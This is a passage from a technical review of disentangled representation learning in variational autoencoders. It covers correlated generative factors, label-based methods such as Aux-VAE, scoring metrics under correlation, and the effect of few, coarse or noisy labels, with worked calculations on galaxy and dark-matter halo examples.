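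This doesn't contradict the proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general. The standard Gaussian prior of an ordinary VAE is a mixture with one component, and affine maps include all rotations, so the latents can still mix. For other priors, the proof's alternative latents come from curved functions, and a decoder that undoes them generally isn't piecewise affine. The radius-dependent rotation is curved too, because it multiplies $z_2$ by the cosine of an angle that depends on $z_1$.

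The guarantee therefore depends on an exact property of the decoder. Kivva and colleagues stress that their models can approximate any distribution, which makes them useful in practice. But a large enough ReLU network can also approximate the curved alternatives arbitrarily closely, so with finite data, a model with the right latents and one with badly mixed latents could fit almost equally well.

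Training a model without $u$ also does nothing to organize its latents around the factors its user cares about. Willetts and Paige point out that one can sort the same objects by shape, colour or both, and that each way of sorting leads to different latents.

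## When the named factors are correlated

Tall people usually have long feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show how a model might combine height and foot length into a single latent for overall size. That latent fits the training data well, but it doesn't help someone who wants to generate an image of a tall person with small feet, or to use the model on a population where height and foot length are less correlated. Labels can be used to distinguish the factors, but some of the penalties used with them assume that the factors are independent.

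### Three independence conditions

| Condition on the factors $s$ | In symbols | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal independence | $p(s) = \prod_j p(s_j)$ | β-VAE, FactorVAE, DIP-VAE, Aux-VAE's decorrelation penalty |
| Independence given $u$ | $p(s\,\vert\,u) = \prod_j p(s_j\,\vert\,u)$ | iVAE, IDVAE, Aux-VAE's conditional prior |
| Independent support | every combination of individually possible values is possible | the Hausdorff penalty described below |

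Marginal independence is the strictest assumption to make about real data. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), which introduced FactorVAE, acknowledges that its definition of disentanglement allows no correlations among factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

Whether factors are independent given $u$ depends on what $u$ contains. If $u$ records age and sex, height and foot length are still correlated among people of the same age and sex, so an iVAE's assumption of conditional independence fails. If $u$ contains height and foot length themselves, knowing $u$ fixes both, and no correlation remains. Aux-VAE's prior uses labels in this second way, centring each guided latent on its own label, so correlated labels can give correlated latents without violating the prior.

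Independent support is weaker than marginal independence. Tall people with small feet may be rare, as long as they exist.

### The step in Aux-VAE's proof that needs independent labels

Aux-VAE's penalties do object to correlated labels. They rest on the claim that, under the prior, guided latent $j'$ is independent of label $u_j$. In their galaxy paper, Ganguli and colleagues argue for this by writing the average of the product $u_j z_{j'}$ as an integral that contains the conditional density $p(z_{j'}|u_j)$. They then put $p(z_{j'})$ in its place, which lets the average split into the mean of $u_j$ times the mean of $z_{j'}$. But $z_{j'}$ is its own label $u_{j'}$ plus noise, so the replacement is valid only if $u_{j'}$ is independent of $u_j$. In general, the prior gives

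$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_j, z_{j'}) = \mathrm{Cov}(u_j, u_{j'})$$

(Even where the argument works, it establishes zero correlation, not independence.)

None of this affected the galaxy experiments, because the Latin hypercube design made the five factors nearly uncorrelated. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that IDVAE may struggle "especially for interdependent generative factors", since all the labels influence each of its latents, but the same design kept them from testing this.

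### Two labels with a correlation of 0.5

Neither Aux-VAE paper includes a worked example with correlated factors. The numbers below are new calculations from the published formulas, using only correlations of the variables themselves ($K = 1$) and a penalty weight of $\lambda_1 = 1$.

Suppose the radius and flux labels have a correlation of 0.5, and scale both to mean 0 and variance 1. The first candidate encoder returns the labels exactly. The second subtracts from each label whatever the other label predicts:

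$$\mu_1 = u_1 - 0.5\,u_2, \qquad \mu_2 = u_2 - 0.5\,u_1$$

| | Latents equal the labels | Other label regressed out |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with own label | 1 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with the other label | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alignment penalty, both latents | 0 | 0.27 |
| Decorrelation penalty, both latents | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.27 |

The penalties are lower for the second encoder, whose latents aren't the named factors. Its first latent measures how large a galaxy is for its brightness. For any correlation $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.5, the penalty is $2\rho$ for exact latents and $2(1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2})$ for regressed latents, which is always smaller.

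The prior pulls the other way. A label spread uniformly over [0, 1] has variance 1/12, so the regressed latent misses its label by a mean square of $0.25/12 = 1/48$. With prior variance 1/64, this adds

$$\frac{1/48}{2/64} \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

per latent, and no rescaling of the latent makes it cheaper. With β at 5, as in the galaxy model, the two latents together would add 6.7 to the loss and save 0.73. The anchor wins easily, though not completely. The best compromise subtracts about 4% of the other label, which lowers the correlation with that label from 0.50 to 0.47. Few users would notice.

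A correlation between a labelled and an unlabelled factor causes a problem that the prior doesn't fix. Suppose only radius has a label, and larger galaxies tend to be brighter. Both the prior and the penalties require the residual latents to be independent of radius. If changing the radius latent didn't affect flux, flux would depend only on the residual latents and would therefore be independent of radius, contradicting the data. So in a perfectly fitted model, changing the radius latent to enlarge a galaxy must also brighten it. Adding a flux label removes this conflict.

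### Halo mass and concentration

The dark matter halo model of Ganguli and colleagues is a natural test of correlated factors because its two labels, mass and concentration, follow a relation that cosmologists have established. The researchers train its encoder and flow-matching decoder together on maps from a simulation of matter and gas, using three projections of each halo along perpendicular lines of sight.

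The guided model produced better images than the unguided model on the energy distance, but by only about one standard deviation, and it did worse on the Sinkhorn distance by nearly seven standard deviations. The two models were nearly equal on two other distances (0.00813 for both on one, and 0.00678 for the guided model against 0.00693 for the unguided model on the other). The guided model also had about 10% more parameters.

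With this model's weights, training should favour latents from which the other label has been regressed out. If the labels had a correlation of 0.5, regressing out the other label would reduce the weighted penalties by about 0.03 per latent and increase the weighted divergence by only about 0.0001. Yet Ganguli and colleagues found that the guided latents reproduce the relation between mass and concentration in the simulation's catalogue. If the other label had been fully regressed out of each latent, the correlation between the two latents would have the opposite sign from the correlation between the labels. So training apparently stopped well short of the solution that minimises the penalties. One possible reason is that the correlation between the labels is weak. Ganguli and colleagues don't report its size, and chance correlations in a batch of 128 average about 0.07, which is enough to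 obscure a weak effect.

The recovered relation doesn't mean that the model can generate realistic pairs of mass and concentration by itself. The program generates a map by encoding a randomly chosen training map and decoding the result, so the pairs come from the training data. Ganguli and colleagues also didn't measure the mass and concentration of the maps in their traversals, so a map that looks more concentrated might also have become more massive. Their scatterplots cover three of the 254 residual latents, and plotting one latent against one label can't distinguish a direct link from one that runs through the other label.

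### What correlated training data does to unsupervised models

Träuble and colleagues prove that a VAE with independent latents has a reason to mix correlated factors. Let $p^*(c)$ be the true distribution of the factors and $p_\theta(c)$ the distribution that the model implies. If the model renders images from factors as the real process does, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \text{constant} - \mathrm{KL}(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c))$$

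A disentangled model gives each factor its own latent. Since the latents are independent under the prior, the factors are also independent under $p_\theta(c)$, so the divergence can't reach zero when the true factors are correlated. An entangled model can therefore achieve a lower divergence than a disentangled one, because it can reach zero. This is worse than the general impossibility result for unsupervised disentanglement, where the disentangled solution scores as well as the entangled ones.

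The incentive is small when the factors are weakly correlated. The smallest possible loss is the mutual information between the factors, which for two Gaussian factors is 0.14 nats per image at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.83 nats at 0.9. The result does not apply to the guided latents in an Aux-VAE, because once their prior is averaged over the labels, these latents are correlated whenever the labels are.

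To see how trained models behave, Träuble and colleagues drew training images so that two factors, scaled to [0, 1], followed

$$p(c_1, c_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(c_1 - c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. The experiments covered six unsupervised VAE methods, each trained with six settings and five seeds, on Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D (images of a robot arm). The entanglement score links each factor to the latents that are important for predicting it, then raises the required importance until the two factors no longer share a connected group of latents. A higher score means the factors are harder to separate. The correlations in the first row are approximate values for continuous factors.

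| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Shapes3D: size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
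| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and small on the other two datasets, where the methods separate the factors less well even without correlation. In models trained on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one latent typically tracked the main trend, in which size and orientation increase together, and another tracked deviations from that trend. This is the same 45-degree rotation as before, but the correlation now makes the models more likely to learn it.

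The mixed latents still contained usable information. Träuble and colleagues tested the model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 on combinations of size and orientation that had essentially zero probability in training. The model reconstructed these combinations, and their codes extended the grid of training codes. This was only one hand-picked model, but the result suggests why a simple repair can work.

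### Repair with a few labels or with pairs

Träuble and colleagues repaired the latents using a small labelled set. They identified the two latents that mattered most for the two correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from those latents to the factors, and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions. This method needs labels only for the correlated factors.

| Labels | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
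|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entanglement at σ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Entanglement at σ = 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With one hundred labels, the regression achieves nearly all of its improvement. At the stronger correlation, though, the score stays well above the 0.08 of models trained on independent factors, however many labels the regression uses. A linear repair also fails if the mixture involves other latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. Replacing the regression with a small neural network helped in those cases.

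Training on pairs of images worked even better. The images in each pair differed in exactly one factor, and no label identified which. When that factor was one of the correlated ones, both of its values were drawn from its distribution given the other, so the pairs preserved the correlation. The resulting models often had perfect DCI scores at every correlation strength. Such pairs are hard to get outside a simulator; a telescope, for example, can't photograph the same galaxy at two radii.

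### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace independence with independent support. For each pair of latents, their penalty takes the values that occur in a minibatch, forms every combination of them, and finds the combination furthest from any code that actually occurred:

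$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{z \in Z_i \times Z_j}\ \min_{z' \in Z_{ij}} \|z - z'\|$$

$Z_i$ is the set of values of latent $i$, and $Z_{ij}$ is the set of pairs that occurred. A reconstruction term stops the network from shrinking all the codes to a single point.

Suppose radius and flux fill a unit square, perhaps with most galaxies near the diagonal. If the latents equal the factors, every combination of latent values occurs, so the penalty is zero however strongly the factors are correlated. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, the square becomes a diamond that leaves the corners of its bounding box empty, and the penalty is 0.5.

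Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models without labels and measured DCI disentanglement on test images with independent factors. The table gives median scores out of 100. The correlated pairs had σ = 0.1. In the last column, one factor was correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2.

| Dataset and method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
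|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Shapes3D, with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| dSprites, β-VAE | 32.2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | – | 11.4 |
| dSprites, with support penalty | 49.9 | 19.7 | 17.3 | – | 15.8 |
| MPI3D, β-VAE | 25.6 | 20.5 | 23.6 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| MPI3D, with support penalty | 32.8 | 28.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 16.1 |

The support penalty improves the scores in every column. On MPI3D, the β-VAE worked best with its divergence term switched off, leaving only the support penalty and reconstruction. Even with the penalty, scores fall sharply as more factors become correlated, and most results on dSprites and MPI3D remain poor.

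One possible reason is geometric. At σ = 0.1, the correlation is about 0.94, and an image in the emptiest corner of the square is $e^{-50}$ times as likely as one on the diagonal. No real dataset would contain such an image, so in practice the data fill a narrow band around the diagonal. If the band extends 0.2 to either side, the penalty favours the wrong latents. It is 0.57 for the true factors but only 0.10 for latents that encode their sum and difference, because a diagonal band is nearly a rectangle in those coordinates.

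Independent support also can't identify the factors alone. If radius $r$ and flux $f$ fill the unit square, so do the latents $r$ and $f^{1+r}$, even though the second depends on both factors. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the biases of the architecture, as other unsupervised methods do. With labels, independent support could be more useful as a substitute for Aux-VAE's decorrelation penalty among the guided latents, since it doesn't penalize them for being as correlated as their labels.

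*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) rewards latents whose combinations remain valid under preset mixing rules, instead of requiring the latents to be independent. On Shapes3D with correlations built in the same way, DCI fell only from 0.837 to 0.801 as the number of correlated pairs rose from zero to three. The paper describes this as adding "0.1 correlation", but 0.1 is the value of σ, so the correlations were very strong. Each setting used three seeds, and the scores without correlation had a standard deviation of 0.105, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

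### Conditioning on the matching label

Labels allow a more direct fix. Aux-VAE's condition that $z_{j'}$ be independent of $u_j$ can be replaced by independence once the matching label is known:

$$u_j \perp z_{j'} \,|\, u_{j'}$$

A flux latent that equals the flux label always satisfies this condition, however strongly flux and radius are correlated. In the earlier example, the covariance between the radius label and the flux latent at a fixed flux label is 0 for exact latents and −0.375 for regressed ones, so penalising this covariance would favour the encoder with exact latents.

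*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) credits this idea to Funke and colleagues (2022), who minimized conditional mutual information instead of covariance. It reports their finding that forcing correlated attributes to have independent representations destroys information about them, while conditional independence can disentangle them.

The 2026 paper deals with correlations that the labels don't reveal. Suppose that galaxies carry the label "spiral", and that barred spirals in the sample tend to be brighter than unbarred ones. Shape and brightness are then correlated even among galaxies with the same label, so enforcing conditional independence would remove information about the bar from the representation of shape. To avoid this, the paper uses clustering to find such hidden modes and conditions on them as well. However, if a cluster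 mixes two modes, training blurs the boundary between them, which makes the next round of clustering worse.

### Priors with dependent latents

A model can also build the dependence into its prior. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend iVAE in this way. Their model, NF-iVAE, has the prior

$$p(z|u) = \frac{Q(z)}{C(u)}\exp\big(T(z)\cdot w(u)\big)$$

Here $Q$ doesn't change with $u$, and $C(u)$ makes the total probability 1. The list $T(z)$ contains at least two functions of each individual latent, as in an iVAE, followed by the outputs of a neural network that takes all the latents as input. The network lets the prior represent almost any dependence among the latents, including one that changes with $u$. An intermediate model, ICE-BeeM, allows dependence in $Q$ but keeps the part that varies with $u$ separate for each latent.

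This flexibility makes training harder because $C(u)$ is intractable. Lu and colleagues therefore train the prior by score matching, which compares the slopes of log-densities with respect to $z$. Since $C(u)$ does not depend on $z$, it drops out. They prove that the latents are still identifiable up to their order and a simple transformation of each one. This requires $u$ to take at least one more value than there are entries in $T(z)$, and those values must have sufficiently varied effects. Each additional network output therefore increases the number of values needed.

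NF-iVAE was tested on two latents that jointly caused an observed outcome, with the outcome and an environment index as $u$. Once the outcome is known, the two latents are correlated. If the outcome is high and one latent is low, the other is probably high. From 4,000 samples across four environments, NF-iVAE recovered both latents up to their order and a nonlinear transformation of each, while an ordinary VAE, iVAE and ICE-BeeM did not. The data matched NF-iVAE's assumptions and had only two latents, so the result is stronger evidence for the theory than for success on images. The theorem also doesn't determine which latent corresponds to which named factor.

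A causal prior goes further and states which factor influences which. Träuble and colleagues mention CausalVAE, a 2020 model by Yang and colleagues that places linear structural equations inside a VAE and needs labels for the factors. In a linear model with two standardized latents and a correlation of 0.5, the equations could be

$$z_1 = \epsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.87\,\epsilon_2$$

with independent noise $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. Raising $z_1$ now has two possible meanings. The user can hold $z_2$ fixed, or hold $\epsilon_2$ fixed and let $z_2$ follow. For halos, this is the difference between a heavier halo with the same concentration and a heavier halo with the concentration typical of its new mass. Both are sensible requests, but an ordinary traversal makes only the first. The opposite causal direction gives the same correlation, so the arrow has to come from prior knowledge,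 interventions or further assumptions.

Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, also criticize independence assumptions that don't fit how the data arose. Their model, DisCoVR, uses a structured prior to separate two blocks of latents, one for what is common to all experimental conditions and one for what is specific to each. Because it only separates blocks, it doesn't align individual latents with named factors.

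### How correlation distorts the scores

Many scores assume that each factor should be related to only one latent. When factors are correlated, even a perfect code fails this test. Shu and colleagues point out that a latent equal to its factor violates the usual definition of modularity, because it also carries information about every other factor correlated with that one.

The table shows five scores for three codes for two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.5. MIG is computed with 20 equally filled bins per variable. The last column shows SAP again, but for a correlation of 0.9.

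| Code | SAP | LDS | MCC | MIG | Consistency | SAP at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents equal the factors | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Other factor regressed out | 0.75 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Sum and difference | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

SAP can't distinguish the perfect code from the regressed one, and LDS scores the regressed one higher. This is a concern for Aux-VAE, which was tuned with LDS. At a correlation of 0.9, SAP scores the sum and difference highest by far, and Träuble and colleagues saw this mixture in trained models. MCC and consistency rank the codes correctly here, but correlation raises the scores they give to wrong codes. If both latents equal the first factor, MCC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for independent factors. If the two latents are swapped, consistency is 0.25 instead of 0.

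Experiments with artificial codes in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) found similar faults. When the factors were as dependent as the design allowed, the FactorVAE, MIG, SAP and modularity scores never reached their maximum. DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores hardly changed with the degree of dependence. The paper argues that they should change, because mixing two nearly identical factors does less harm than mixing unrelated ones.

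Averaging scores over all factors also hides entanglement. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend in the standard scores as the correlation grew, whether the test images had correlated or independent factors. When they scored only the two correlated factors, DCI revealed the entanglement, while the other scores showed weak trends or none.

If a simulator is available, the simplest remedy is to train on correlated factors and test on independent ones, as Roth and colleagues did. Some test images will then show combinations that were rare or absent in training, so a low score may reflect unfamiliar images as well as mixed latents. Measuring consistency on pairs sampled with the training correlation avoids this problem, but the matching test of restrictiveness loses power. At a correlation of 0.94, redrawing one factor while holding the other fixed changes the redrawn factor only about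 a third as much as it would if the two were independent.

Factors in observational data cannot be sampled independently, so the targets have to change. The correlations between labels and guided latents should match the correlations among the labels, rather than being one for matching pairs and zero for all others. Similarly, predicting radius from the flux label and the flux latent should work no better than predicting it from the flux label alone.

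## Incomplete, coarse and noisy labels

Most of the models described so far had an exact label for every training image. A simulator can supply that, but a telescope or a hospital usually can't. Real labels can be defective in four ways:

- Few labelled images: an astronomer has measured the radius of 100 galaxies out of 100,000.
- Unlabelled factors: every galaxy has a radius label, but none has a flux label.
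- Coarse values: the label is "small", "medium" or "large" instead of a number.
- Wrong values: some radii are mistakes, or the measuring method is biased.

### One hundred labelled images

*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment on these defects. It trained more than 52,000 models on dSprites, Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, with labels for either 100 or 1,000 images. One hundred images is about 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. The labels were exact, binned (at most five values per factor), noisy (each value had a 10% chance of being random) or partial (only two randomly chosen factors had labels).

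They compared two ways to use the labels. The first is model selection. For each of four unsupervised methods, they trained 36 models, computed a disentanglement score such as MIG on the labelled images, and kept the best-scoring one. This avoids relying on the ELBO or the reconstruction error, neither of which reliably identifies the good runs.

The second is semi-supervised training, which uses the labels in the loss itself. With $h(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$ and labels scaled to run from 0 to 1, the extra loss for a labelled image is the cross-entropy

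$$R = -\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big[u_j\log h(\mu_j) + (1-u_j)\log\big(1-h(\mu_j)\big)\Big]$$

The printed objective adds this loss to a quantity that training maximizes, which must be a sign error. The loss is smallest when $h(\mu_j) = u_j$, so a label of 0.5 corresponds to a latent value of 0, and a label of 0.9 to 2.2. The latent therefore increases nonlinearly with its factor. This violates Aux-VAE's explicitness condition, but it suits a standard Gaussian prior, which also centres the latents on zero. The loss matches the first $d$ latents to the $d$ factors in order, so each factor has a latent assigned in advance.

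A squared error between $h(\mu_j)$ and $u_j$ worked significantly worse. One likely reason is that its gradient almost vanishes when $h(\mu_j)$ is close to 0 or 1, even if the prediction is badly wrong.

### Training on the labels or selecting with them

With 100 exactly labelled images, a semi-supervised model came first in 70.5% of trials, each of which used a random dataset and disentanglement score. Half of the eight methods were semi-supervised, so chance alone would give 50%. The share fell to 67.5% with noisy labels, 64.8% with binned labels and 50.0% with partial labels. The share for partial labels rose to 62.6% with 1,000 labelled images.

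The advantage also depends on the score used for selection. SAP is unreliable with 100 labelled images because it trains classifiers on them, and Cars3D has 183 car models to distinguish. MIG and DCI disentanglement work well with 100. The next table shows how often semi-supervised training beat MIG-based selection for the same method. The figures are averages over the four methods, calculated from the rates that Locatello and colleagues give.

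| Labels used in training | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 60% | 75% |
| Binned | 57% | 71% |
| Noisy | 57% | 69% |
| Partial | 41% | 60% |
| Exact, with the order of values scrambled | 35% | 45% |

With good selection, training on 100 labelled images has only a modest advantage over using them for selection, and with partial labels selection does better, perhaps partly because the test scores cover every factor. A semi-supervised model could align its latents perfectly with the two labelled factors and still score badly on the rest. Locatello and colleagues say it isn't clear how to adapt the scores to this case, so the result needn't discourage someone who only wants a radius latent. They recommend labelling more factors coarsely rather than fewer factors precisely.

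The last row compares training on scrambled labels with selection on exact ones. Scrambling renumbers a factor's values at random, so neighbouring sizes no longer have neighbouring labels. Semi-supervised training did much worse with scrambled labels, even though the disentanglement scores don't depend on the order of values. The cross-entropy loss evidently relies on a meaningful order, which a factor such as car identity doesn't have.

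Unlabelled images also help a lot. Locatello and colleagues trained encoders on the labelled images alone, without a decoder or a divergence term. On SmallNORB, these encoders had lower DCI scores than the methods that used unlabelled images.

These win rates don't measure whether each latent matches its assigned factor, because the scores ignore the order of the latents. The most direct evidence is a table of the mutual information between each factor and each latent. A larger weight on the supervised loss reduced the entries for factors and latents not assigned to each other, although those entries would also shrink if the latents lost information. In the earlier study of unsupervised methods, stronger penalties had no such effect.

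### Why a few labels can be enough

If the unlabelled images already determine the latents up to a rotation or reflection, the labels only have to identify that rotation or reflection. With $d$ latents, $d$ labelled images are enough if their codes point in sufficiently different directions.

*Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (Jacobsen and Duraisamy, 2021) describes an experiment close to this ideal case. Two factors determined each simulated field, and their values formed four clusters at the corners of a square. A VAE with two latents and a standard Gaussian prior never separated the factors. With a learned prior, it separated them in about half of 50 runs, and in the failed runs the latent representation was typically rotated by about 45 degrees.

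They then added labelled examples to 512 unlabelled ones. Results became consistently good when about 1% of the examples (roughly five fields) had labels. At 3% to 8%, different runs learned nearly identical latents. The number of labels didn't affect the training losses, so the labels seem to have selected among solutions that fit the data equally well.

For a labelled example, they minimize

$$-\log q_\phi(u|x) = \sum_j\left[\frac{(u_j-\mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2} + \log\sigma_j\right] + \text{constant}$$

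This loss encourages the encoder's variance to match its actual prediction error, whereas Aux-VAE pulls the variance towards a fixed $\tau^2$. Jacobsen and Duraisamy first tried a divergence from a target distribution for each labelled example, but found that training needed unreasonably small steps and had no obvious way to choose the target's variance.

Five labels won't be enough in general. The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement also allows curved transformations of the latents, and a few labeled points can't rule those out. A model with ten latents has many more possible rotations than a model with two.

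### Giving the true label to the decoder

The cross-entropy loss trains only the encoder, so the decoder may still ignore the labelled latents. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An Improved Semi-Supervised VAE for Learning Disentangled Representations*, address this with a model called LaRVAE. For each labelled image, the program decodes the image a second time, with the true labels in place of the encoder's estimates. With weights $a$ and $b$, the loss is

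$$\mathcal{L}_{unsup} + a\,\|\mu_{aux}-u\|^2 + b\Big(-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x|u,z_{rec})\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_{rec}|x)\,\|\,p(z_{rec})\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the loss of an ordinary unsupervised method, the second trains the encoder to predict the labels, and the third trains the decoder to use them.

Nie and colleagues added the third term to the semi-supervised methods from the few-labels study and trained six models per setting on dSprites, Shapes3D and Isaac3D, a synthetic dataset with nine factors. In most cases, the added term clearly improved MIG and reduced the distance between predicted and true labels. Unlike MIG, this distance depends on the order of the latents, so it tests whether each latent has its intended meaning. In one Shapes3D example, changing the object-colour label changed the object's shape in the older model and its colour in LaRVAE. LaRVAE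 still sometimes drew walls in the wrong colour.

The labelled share was 1% to 2.5%. On dSprites, even 1% is more than 7,000 images, so these results don't show that LaRVAE would help someone with only 100 labelled images.

Nie and colleagues also varied the number of residual latents from 0 to 50 on dSprites. Above five, adding more seemed to improve the scores, and they saw no sign that label information was moving into them. But each labelled image had labels for all the factors, and they left partly labelled factors to future work.

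Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised Disentanglement with Independent Vector Variational Autoencoders*, pursue the more modest goal of separating one vector of class factors from another of style factors. They use a small labelled set and an extra term that encourages the two vectors to be independent. The labels don't identify the individual style latents.

Aux-VAE, by contrast, needs a label for every training image. For an unlabelled image, one could average the conditional prior over the possible labels, but the published experiments don't test this.

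### Coarse values

Binning did little harm in the few-labels study, perhaps because binned labels still correlate strongly with the factor. If a factor is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each value is replaced with the midpoint of one of five equal bins, the label's correlation with the factor is 0.98. With two bins it is 0.87.

The remaining risk is that the latent reproduces the label bins rather than the true radius. Galaxies of radius 0.45 and 0.55 both get the label 0.5, so a latent that tracks the true radius has a mean squared difference of 1/300 from its label. With Aux-VAE's prior variance of 1/64, this difference adds only 0.11 nats per galaxy to the loss, which better reconstruction can easily offset. Under the $1/n$ rule for 16,384 galaxies, it adds 27 nats per galaxy.

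Training would then favour a guided latent with five steps, and a residual latent could store each galaxy's position within its bin. For evenly spread radii, this position is independent of the binned label, so the decorrelation penalty wouldn't detect the leak. A user who moved the guided latent smoothly from 0.5 to 0.7 would pass through codes that never occurred in training.

Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, argue that a latent shouldn't equal a coarse label. The label "young" leaves out most of what makes a particular face look young. If a latent stores only the label, the details have to go into the other latents, where they mix with the details of every other label. The user can then switch a label such as "smiling" on or off, but can't make a smile slightly broader or choose among different smiles.

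Their model, CCVAE, gives each label its own group of latents. In a simplified version, each labelled image adds this term to the ELBO:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\Big[\sum_i \log q(u_i\,|\,z_{c,i})\Big]$$

Here $z_{c,i}$ is the group of latents for label $i$, and the classifier for that label takes only this group as input. The group must therefore contain enough information to predict the label, but it can also hold finer detail. The full model adds a conditional prior $p(z_{c,i}|u_i)$, from which a user can sample many different smiles.

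For galaxies labelled only "small" or "large", such a group of latents could preserve the continuous range of sizes. However, the loss would align only the group as a whole, without assigning size to a particular latent within it. The classifier term also doesn't prevent other groups from encoding the same information.

### Factors with no label

In Aux-VAE, the residual latents are supposed to take care of unlabelled factors. Ganguli and colleagues describe them in the halo study as free to capture "unknown unknowns". The galaxy experiments tested this by changing which factors had labels. Each model had ten latents:

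| Labelled factors | Guided latents | Residual latents | Factors without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5 | 5 | none |
| Radius and both shears | 3 | 7 | flux, psf |
| Flux and psf | 2 | 8 | radius, both shears |

The guided latents scored well on LDS and SAP in all three cases. To measure image quality, Ganguli and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, $a$ and $b$:

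$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2m_am_b + C_1)(2c_{ab} + C_2)}{(m_a^2+m_b^2+C_1)(v_a+v_b+C_2)}$$

The $m$'s are the patches' mean brightnesses, the $v$'s are their variances, $c_{ab}$ is their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

Aux-VAE reconstructed the galaxies about as well as β-VAE, even with labels for only flux and psf. IDVAE's reconstructions became noticeably worse as the labels covered fewer of the important factors. Its implementation had no extra latents to make up for the missing labels.

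Ganguli and colleagues also used SSIM in the noise test described earlier. Noise in the residual latents did no damage when all five factors were labelled, but a lot when only flux and psf were. Noise in the guided latents did the most damage with all five labelled, less with radius and shear, and the least with flux and psf. Without the important labels, the model had evidently encoded the information needed to draw a galaxy in the residual latents instead.

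The sizes of these effects are harder to interpret because the number of latents that receive noise differs between cases and the two groups of latents have different scales. A guided latent for an evenly spread label has a standard deviation of about 0.29, compared with 1 for a residual latent under its prior, so the same noise is about 3.5 times as large relative to the guided latent's normal variation. The noise can also push guided latents outside the range of 0 to 1 that the decoder was trained on.

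The noise test can't show that any single residual latent has a meaning. Rotating the residual latents, and having the decoder undo the rotation, makes each latent a mix of several factors. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the test results still have exactly the same distribution.

The same objection applies to the similarity maps that Ganguli and colleagues drew from the residual latents. Galaxies with similar values of the unlabelled factors grouped together, which shows that the residual latents contain information about those factors. But the maps depend only on distances between codes, which rotation preserves, so they can't show whether each latent matches a single factor. For the model with flux and psf labels, the paper lists flux among the factors that the residual latents capture. This is probably a mistake for radius, since the guided latents were supposed to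 cover flux. If it isn't a mistake, information about flux leaked into the residual latents.

Ganguli and colleagues suggest that future work could use residual latents to test whether a new measurement adds anything, by training a model without the measurement and checking whether it aligns with what the latents have learned. This check should use all the residual latents together, because the measurement may correspond to a direction that isn't an axis. Even then, the theory allows a latent from which radius can be read perfectly to change an unlabelled factor when the latent is varied.

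### Separate latents and separate uncertainty

Ganguli and Constantinescu use Aux-VAE for Bayesian inverse problems, in which the goal is to infer an unknown field $x$, such as the heat conductivity at every point of a plate, from a few noisy sensor readings $y$. They freeze the trained decoder $G$ and use it to define the prior:

$$u \sim p(u), \quad z_{aux}|u \sim \mathcal{N}(u,\tau^2 I), \quad z_{rec} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I), \quad x = G(z_{aux}, z_{rec}), \quad y = F(x) + \varepsilon$$

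$F$ is a physical model that predicts the readings from the field. The experiments use the simplification $z_{aux} = u$, so the unknowns are the named parameters and the residual latents. These are independent before any measurement, but the measurements can make them dependent.

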